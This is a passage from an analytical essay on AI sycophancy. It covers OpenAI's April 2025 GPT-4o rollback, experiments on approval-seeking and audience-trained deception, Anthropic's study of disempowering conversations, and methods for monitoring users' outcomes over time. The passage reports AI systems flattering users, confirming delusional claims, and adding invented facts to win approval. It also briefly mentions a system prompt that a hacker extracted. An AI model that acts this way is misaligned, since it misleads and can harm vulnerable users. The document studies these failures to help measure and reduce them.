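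*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the updated model. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers made many versions of the model, each with a slightly different recipe, and the company gave the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

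The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought something was off. One member said it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. HH had good scores and A/B results, but OpenAI's testers had doubts about it. In its post-mortem, OpenAI said it decided to launch because users who had tried the model responded well, and called that decision "the wrong call".

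The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged approval-seeking, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss approval-seeking. If they are right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than its post-mortem suggests. Its release process had no formal test for approval-seeking, although one was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

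The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI described more serious problems, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

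That version, known as GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already included it in his criticism that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG to preserve the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In the worked example, too, undoing one release removes only the latest step of the drift.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts how much each route contributed. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs ratings in training before. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. The update may have added a new signal or given more weight to a kind of data already in use. The Times reports that the teams who examined HH concluded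 they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its instructions, which he said told it to "match the user's vibe". He is the only source for that text. Still, OpenAI's emergency fix was a change to the system prompt, so the company evidently believed that instructions could alter the behaviour.

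Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the episode as reward hacking, in which a model exploits its feedback to win superficial approval. That fits the training route but doesn't explain why people at OpenAI trusted the A/B results over their own testers. The brief also criticises OpenAI for releasing the model despite issues the company had recognised.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

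After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for approval-seeking before release, give testers' impressions more weight, add an optional early trial for interested users, and announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. In its first statement, it said it would let users choose among personalities and give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

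OpenAI has acted on some of this. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, compared it with GPT-4o that October and found it better at detecting mental health problems, but not at spotting harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab found it much improved in simulated crises but still weak when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, and users can pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly".

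OpenAI also announces its updates more openly. When it replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it said the new one made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine and law, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI let paying users keep the old model for three months. Its release notes for September 2026 cover changes as minor as which models ChatGPT's voice feature can use. The figures Axios quotes measure accuracy, however, and a model can become more accurate without becoming less flattering.

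The promise to block launches is the most important and the hardest to check, because outsiders see the model a company releases, not the candidates it rejected or the results that led it to reject them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, notes that independent evaluators must take companies' few public reports on usage at face value.

The commercial pressure has continued. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. It was more capable by most measures. VentureBeat reports that it scored 94.6% on a 2025 mathematics test, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, but that people often still preferred GPT-4o's warmer style. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to it. He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked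 to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for a time after users protested, then announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, which it estimates at about 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. Some of them objected to the newer model's comparatively cold personality. This small group was vocal, and a company that listened mainly to complaints would hear far more from them than from people whom a flattering model had quietly harmed.

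### Usage targets and intentions

Companies do not usually say that they want people to spend as long as possible with a chatbot. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. A company can truthfully deny that it maximises time spent and still choose its releases by how many people return each day.

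Return visits carry information about usefulness, since people stop opening an assistant that gives bad answers. But users came back to HH more often and OpenAI withdrew it within days, which shows the weakness of Wong's argument.

Turley told the Times that when OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flattering. According to Tom's Hardware, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, believes OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to encourage delusional thinking to lengthen conversations and increase revenue. The article offers no internal evidence of such a plan, and the documented events can be explained without one.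 A team can get the same result by accident if it adds a popular reward signal and releases the version with the best return rate.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology around 2020, when the companion app Replika was using it. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance to people who asked about eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish that flattery caused each crisis.

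### Why approval is a poor guide to good advice

A company could defend relying on users' approval by saying that people know best whether advice has helped them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim for advice on personal conflicts. It first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for general advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper reports the models' average rate as 48% above the human rate, which would be about 87% if it means percentage points.

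The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one in which somebody asks whether it was wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply says that the absence of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". A third set contained 6,560 statements about actions such as lying or forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

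For the advice questions and the statements about harmful actions, the researchers counted only responses that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. The typical model's rates are therefore based on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. Its other responses were neutral or only implied a view. The researchers report the same pattern when they count the responses in other ways. In the Reddit cases the human rate is zero by design, so even a model with no bias would exceed it whenever it misjudged a post. But 51% is a high rate of misjudgment, and every error favours the user. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

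Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how agreement affects the person receiving it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

| Effect of the agreeing version compared with the disagreeing one | First imagined-dispute experiment | Real conflict |
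|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The ratings of quality and future use come from an earlier version of the paper, which Cheng and colleagues posted in October 2025. Participants also trusted the agreeing version more, by 6% to 9%. They described the agreeing and disagreeing versions as objective or fair about equally often, so many apparently didn't notice the flattery. Making the tone friendlier or more mechanical did not change how right people felt, and neither did telling them that a human had written the reply. A rule requiring a neutral tone or an "AI-generated" label would therefore probably not reduce this harm.

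An A/B test that recorded ratings and return visits would thus favour the version that left people less willing to apologise. People's stated intentions can differ from their behaviour, but HH did win on actual return visits. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, users likewise gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

The experiments exaggerate the differences between ordinary assistants, because the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Anyone would probably prefer the first. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so the disagreeing version may sometimes have condemned people unfairly. A neutral assistant would be a better comparison. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues included one and found much smaller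 effects, though on different outcomes.

### Models that compete for an audience

If one company makes its product more appealing through flattery or exaggeration, its competitors have a reason to do the same. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this kind of pressure with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two versions of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about real news stories. For each pair, 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choices. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's reasons.

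The trained models won more often against their original versions. They also produced more harmful content in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The table gives the percentage of outputs that GPT-4o flagged before training and after the training variant that included the audience's reasons.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
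|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

In one sales pitch, the model said a watch case was silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Nobody had asked for false claims. The simulated audience saw only the two pitches or posts and could not check them.

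The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while Llama's rate fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the other raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more but sold hardly any more of them, so the link between sales gains and deception is loose.

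El and Zou checked the simulation against real people only for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The study is therefore good evidence that training on an audience's choices can increase false claims as a side effect. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because someone who talks to an assistant every day has more chances to discover a lie than a shopper who reads one pitch. The models are also much smaller than the ones companies offer to the public.

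### Evidence that the pressure has limits

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that talking to a flattering chatbot can improve people's choices. The study gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked for a few minutes to a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 with instructions that imitated ordinary ChatGPT. In a third condition, it was also instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

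The ordinary chatbot was approval-seeking. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to flatter people in all 30 tasks. But it drew people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Without a chatbot, the two groups were about one standard deviation apart, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the gap. People also made smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

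This is probably because a chatbot can favour the user's side and still mention something the user had overlooked. Someone inclined to give a stranger nothing may hear three reasons to keep the money and one to share it, and not have thought of the last one. The more flattering chatbot mentioned fewer such points, and the gap between the groups stayed about as wide as it would have been without any conversation. Approval-seeking therefore reduced the benefit of the advice, even though the ordinary version was helpful overall.

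The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, though about two thirds did so to a lesser degree than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. This tendency showed no clear upward trend among models released since 2024. Kirk and colleagues did measure a rise in relationship-seeking up to 2025, but a model can become warmer without agreeing more.

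Participants also did not want more flattery than they already had. They rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference could be due to chance. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer agreement. People may prefer an assistant that usually takes their side to one that condemns them, but dislike one that never finds fault.

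If users have a preferred level of agreement, the drift in the worked example would slow as an assistant approached that level, because more agreeable candidates would no longer get better figures. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to roughly what users want. That would explain the lack of a trend, but it would also mean that commercial metrics helped set today's level of approval-seeking. A short test can misjudge the preferred level, as with HH, which users in the A/B test liked but many others complained about as soon as it was released.

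The experiment covers a limited range of decisions. Few people's sense of identity depends much on how they estimate a tax bill, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that approval-seeking may do more harm in areas such as politics or personal conflict. Their participants also had no history with the chatbot, unlike the people in the Times investigation, some of whom talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

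Even at these low stakes, participants' confidence was a poor measure of how well the advice worked. The more flattering chatbot made them surer of their decisions than the ordinary one did. In tasks with a correct answer, it reduced their errors by less, though this difference was not always statistically significant. A company that asked users how confident they felt after a conversation would have chosen the more flattering chatbot, even though it helped them less.

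## Monitoring what happens to users over time

Outcome monitoring means measuring what happens to the same users over weeks or months. Developers need it because ratings, return visits and users' confidence right after a conversation don't show whether the advice left them better off. Monitoring doesn't fix failures by itself, but without it developers can't tell whether a new rule or training change has reduced a harm that builds slowly.

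Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give a hypothetical example in which someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant keeps confirming the same account, and the user finds it harder to consider any other. They add that change alone isn't harm, since good advice changes people too, so anyone assessing an assistant has to say which bad outcome they are looking for.

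### Six steps

Suppose a developer wants to release a warmer version of its assistant but worries that it will make users dependent. The developer could test this as follows.

1. Choose an outcome. "Wellbeing" is too vague, but "has tried to cut down and failed" is something a survey can count.
2. Take a baseline, because some people will already answer yes before they see the new version.
3. Follow the same people. A comparison of this month's users with next month's would miss everyone who left.
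4. Keep a comparison group. A random set of users, called a holdout group, stays on the old version, so that news events or school holidays affect both groups.
5. Fix in advance the result that triggers action, for example a share of yes answers that is 0.2 percentage points higher in the new version's group after three months.
6. Name the person who must act on it, who should have the power to withdraw the version and no bonus that depends on user numbers.

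A company under commercial pressure will find the last two steps the hardest. In April 2025, OpenAI let good A/B test results outweigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

A trigger fixed in advance also protects the developer from false alarms. A developer who checks 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one alarm even if the new version harms nobody. Searching through subgroups of users creates the same problem. But the average alone can hide harm to a small group. If a new version lowers the wellbeing of 2% of users by one standard deviation and raises everyone else's by 0.02 standard deviations, the average barely moves. The developer should therefore choose a few vulnerable groups beforehand and measure both the average change and the number of people who cross a set threshold.

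### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Developers already hold their users' conversations, so the easiest way to look for problems is to have a language model read them. In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues did this with 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, make judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

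The paper explains the three kinds with the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant creates reality distortion potential if it leads her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It creates value judgment distortion potential if she lets it decide for her whether jobs matter more than wildlife. It creates action distortion potential if it writes her public comment and she submits it without checking that she agrees with it.

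Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-step scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one step only on the severe cases. The filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating.

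Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a mental health crisis. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

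Reality distortion mostly came from approval-seeking. Claude more often confirmed what a user already believed than invented something false. In some conversations, users said relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". The users returned with larger claims, and most of these conversations escalated.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had taken an action they regretted. Some sent a message that Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

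The researchers studied approval ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above baseline where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below it where they had acted against their values. People seem to mark Claude down once they notice the harm, and a person with a false belief usually hasn't noticed. Anthropic's own reward model did little to discourage disempowering answers. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite them, and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed.

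Flagged conversations became more common among those that users rated, especially after May 2025. Newer models might have caused this, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

The study's main limitation is that privacy restrictions confined it to single transcripts, although its rating scale depends on repeated behavior. A user counts as moderate for value judgments if she "regularly" asks the assistant what is right, and as severe if she does so systematically. Someone who asks one such question in each of 30 short conversations could be rated mild each time.

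The published rate of severe reality distortion potential, 0.076% of conversations, doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week. If the problem occurred at random, about a third of users would encounter it at least once in a year (1 − 0.99924⁵²⁰ ≈ 33%). If the same people encountered it every time, only 0.076% of users would be affected, but each would have 520 such conversations. The developer should probably change the model for everyone in the first case and look for a small group in serious trouble in the second. Sharma and colleagues call for studies that cover several sessions, along with interviews and randomised trials.

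### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many users show each of three kinds of warning sign.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
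| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Some users appear in more than one row.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and analysed real conversations. In the post, OpenAI gives no error rates for the system that flags conversations, and warns that small differences in method can change the results a great deal. Suppose 1,500 people in a million show signs of attachment. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would report about 2,350 people, or 0.23% instead of the true 0.15%. If an update made it wrongly flag two in 1,000, the estimate would rise to 0.33% even if the users had not changed.

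A weekly figure also can't show whether the same people are counted each time. The same 1.2 million people could appear all year, or a different 1.2 million could appear every week, which would total about 62 million people over the year.

The post also reports that ChatGPT now gives 65% to 80% fewer responses that fall short of OpenAI's standard in these conversations, but not whether the people who received better responses recovered or relied on ChatGPT less. The standard is partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who scored the same responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

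OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable, and its main posts on the subject since then have given no new estimates of how many users are affected. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) says that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and that the company now tests models on simulated long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In internal tests across several conversations, the summaries raised the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but they don't cover emotional reliance.

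A regular series looks feasible because OpenAI already publishes one on a less sensitive subject, what adults use ChatGPT for. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* describes this monthly breakdown, which software produces by classifying a million sampled messages. At the 2025 rates, such a sample would contain about 300 messages with signs of emotional attachment. A rise of a quarter from one month to the next would usually be distinguishable from chance variation if OpenAI kept the classifier unchanged.

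### Usage logs and surveys

Usage logs show how long each account is active without anyone having to read the conversations. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, covered in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), found that they used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours in a row. The low average could still hide a small number of teenagers in serious difficulty.

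OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of these users would have stopped without the reminder, and OpenAI could estimate how many by withholding it from a random tenth of long sessions.

Unlike logs, surveys can show whether someone has tried to stop using AI, but they may need to run for a long time. In the experiment behind *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), people used AI for five weeks in summer 2024. One of the two groups grew more attached to it, but neither reported a measurable rise in dependency. The researchers thought five weeks might be too short, so they surveyed 114 of the same people a year later.

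Surveys that follow people over time lose some of them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. If the people who came to harm were the least likely to reply, the survey would understate the harm. The paper corrects for this statistically, but any such correction rests on assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Its main analysis includes the 108 people who had given up chatbots, whom a study of current users would have missed.

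*Beyond Her* (2026) followed vulnerable users of role-play companions and found that nearly 44% had lower and more volatile emotional states during and after use. Among people with mild distress, most of the benefit lasted only for the day, and their mood worsened after they stopped. A classifier that reads transcripts can't detect this later decline, because people produce no transcripts after they stop using the assistant.

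### Taking the assistant away

Surveys that link heavy use with loneliness can't rule out that the link exists because lonely people use assistants more. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) cites evidence from Folk and Dunn that people with weaker social connections later rely more on AI companionship, and advises researchers to estimate effects in both directions. The best way to avoid the problem is to randomly assign how much people use assistants.

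Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites and checked for messages sent from other devices. Participants answered surveys before, during and after the two weeks, and the researchers registered their main outcomes in advance.

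Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, a small effect. That group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. The researchers detected no change in emotional state, general wellbeing or time spent working. The gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial (0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered).

Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the effect can't come only from people who treat it as a friend. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. The effect was larger for people who had had accounts longer, but didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. A company that looked for trouble only among its heaviest daily users might therefore miss other users who were affected.

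Self-selection remains a problem. Zhao and colleagues enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the other group. A developer can avoid part of this by randomly assigning versions among all its users, including those who would never volunteer for a study. But it can't secretly take the assistant away from them, so withdrawal trials will always depend on volunteers.

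The trial was also small for the effect it found. Zhao and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With one survey at the end, a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. Surveying people several times reduces that number, but another team should still repeat the trial with more people.

### How many people a developer would need

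Serious harms are usually yes-or-no events that happen to few people, and they need far larger groups. Suppose 1.0% of users on the old version say they have tried to cut down and failed, and the developer wants to know if the new version raises this to 1.2%. The number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is:

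7.84 × (0.009900 + 0.011856) / 0.002² ≈ 42,600

In groups of that size, about 426 people on the old version and 511 on the new one would answer yes.

A trial of 2,000 people, about the size of Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, would produce, on average, 10 yes answers in one group and 12 in the other, and would have only about a 7% chance of finding a significant difference. The smallest rise it could reliably detect is from 1.0% to about 2.7%. Yet across 900 million weekly users, a rise of 0.2 points means 1.8 million more people in difficulty.

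The two groups together come to about 85,000 people, fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. For a rarer sign, such as possible psychosis or mania, which 0.07% of users show, detecting a 20% relative increase would take about 616,000 people in each group. OpenAI could also run a study of that size, but a university could not.

If only 37% of people answered the later survey, as in the Character.AI study, each group would have to start with about 115,000 people to make up for dropouts. A developer could count flagged conversations instead of running surveys, but the counts might be misleading. A warmer assistant may encourage people to talk about distress they already had, and a classifier would record this as a rise in distress. It would be safer to survey a random sample of each group as well.

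### Reports from users and families

Some harms are too rare or too varied for any planned survey to detect. Medicines regulators have the same problem, so they collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes extending Britain's reporting scheme, the Yellow Card, to mental health harms from AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system in which developers and users report incidents, and cites existing American systems such as the one for vaccines. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes how such a system might work. People who believe a particular AI system has harmed them would submit reports, and the reporting system's operator would pool these over time to find patterns that no single report would reveal.

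Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody chose to track in advance, and families can report on behalf of someone who has died or doesn't see the problem. But a count of reports doesn't show how many people were at risk or how many cases went unreported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched the OECD's incident database for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm. It found 8 full matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Chatbot use, press coverage and the number of lawsuits also grew over that time. One entry in the case study comes from OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so a company that publishes such an estimate may add to the count.

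### What each instrument could detect

These instruments suit different failures.

| Failure | Classifiers over transcripts | Usage logs | Repeated surveys or tests | Randomised holdout | Outside reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice unsafe because of a fact the model can't see | Rarely, as the fact and the injury are both missing from the text | No | Only if the survey asks about injuries | Only if the harm is fairly common | Yes, if the user connects the harm with the advice |
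| Signs of distress scattered over many messages | Yes, if the classifier reads all of them | No | Partly | Yes, between two versions | Severe cases |
| Emotional dependence | Signs, but rarely the effects on the user's life | Heavy use, but not loss of control | Yes | Yes, including the cause | Severe cases |
| Loss of skill | No | No | Yes, with a test taken without AI | Yes, with the same test | Unlikely, since people rarely notice |
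| Approval-seeking | Yes | No, because flattery can raise use and look like success | Partly, through changes in beliefs or behaviour | Yes, if the outcome isn't approval | Obvious cases, such as April 2025 |

Skill loss has the fewest instruments, and schools and employers are better placed than developers to use them.

### Simulated months

Some benchmarks meant to test long-term effects only simulate the passage of time. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tests assistants for people who care for sick or elderly relatives, and defines "longitudinal" as "across weeks/months, not a single chat". Its 17 scripted scenarios involve no real users and last from 3 to just over 20 exchanges. The longest are split into sessions, separated by gaps that exist only in the script, such as "3 months later".

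The benchmark is still useful. The four models it tested recognised between 11.8% and 44.8% of crises, and a model that fails in a script will probably fail with real people. Madad also sets the pass mark in advance, requiring a score of at least 70% and no automatic failures, such as missing an explicit statement about suicide. But a scripted carer can't become lonelier or lose a skill because of what the model tells her. Peart and colleagues' 21-message conversations and simulated long conversations like OpenAI's have the same limit. They test whether a model replies well given a long history, but measuring how users change requires following real people for weeks.

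### Privacy

Many people would object to outcome monitoring as surveillance. A company has to link a person's conversations to follow her over time, and a record that she is emotionally dependent on a chatbot could reach an advertiser, an insurer or a court. Anthropic limited its study to single transcripts, which was a reasonable protection against this but meant the study could not follow anyone over time.

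A developer can monitor a product without keeping a file on each person. To compare two versions, it needs only the totals, such as 426 people flagged in one group and 511 in the other. A program could score each account, add the result to its group's total and delete the score. Companies already link each person's visits over time to calculate how many return, so the new intrusions would be reading sensitive messages and briefly holding a score for each account.

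If the developer keeps only totals, it can't contact the people behind them or later check a subgroup that nobody thought of at the start. Users would also have to trust that it had deleted the scores. For questions that need longer records, it could recruit volunteers. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of the 442 people who answered the last survey also chose to share data on their ChatGPT use. These records were useful because those people said they were using AI less after two weeks without it, but the records showed no significant difference between the groups. Where a company must keep something about an individual, it could follow the limited form of OpenAI's safety summaries, which have a narrow purpose and an expiry date.

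### Companies grading themselves

Most of the figures above come from the companies whose products they describe. Anthropic used Claude to judge conversations with Claude, and OpenAI chose the definitions behind its estimates. A company can also choose which numbers to publish and when to stop publishing them.

Companies that evaluate their own assistants sometimes publish unflattering findings. Anthropic reported that users preferred some of the conversations it was most worried about, and it published its classification prompts so that others could apply them to other assistants. Outsiders can also run some studies without the company's permission, as Zhao and colleagues did with a browser extension.

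On the day OpenAI published its figures on teenagers, Common Sense Media reported that, in tests with more than a dozen accounts, ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenage accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Korea Times quotes OpenAI's reply that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active, which can take hours. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. Only OpenAI has the server records that would probably settle the dispute.

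The strongest arrangement would have outsiders choose the outcome and the trigger, the company run the comparison on its own users, and an auditor with access to the records check the count. Companies are unlikely to accept this voluntarily if the results could stop a popular release, so it would probably require a legal right of access to their data.

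## Training on later outcomes instead of immediate approval

A developer that followed its users for months could train on what it found, as well as count the people who came to harm. Some people would therefore say that dependence, lost skills and flattery are ordinary training problems. Assistants flatter people and give students complete answers because developers reward responses that people like at the time. If developers rewarded responses that turned out to help, training would produce more of those.

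The reward could be the user's judgement once she knows the consequences, or a measured outcome such as a test taken without AI. Mitchell and colleagues propose using long-term measurements of users as constraints on training or as a score to maximise. These approaches would not fully solve the problem of hidden user context. But an injury would lower the reward, so a model that had recommended fasting to people on insulin might learn to ask about medication.

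### Feedback given in hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a version of this idea that simulates outcomes instead of waiting for real ones. Users who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess. An assistant can therefore earn a high rating by raising their hopes. If they rate the advice after seeing the result, the assistant has to help them choose well to earn a high rating.

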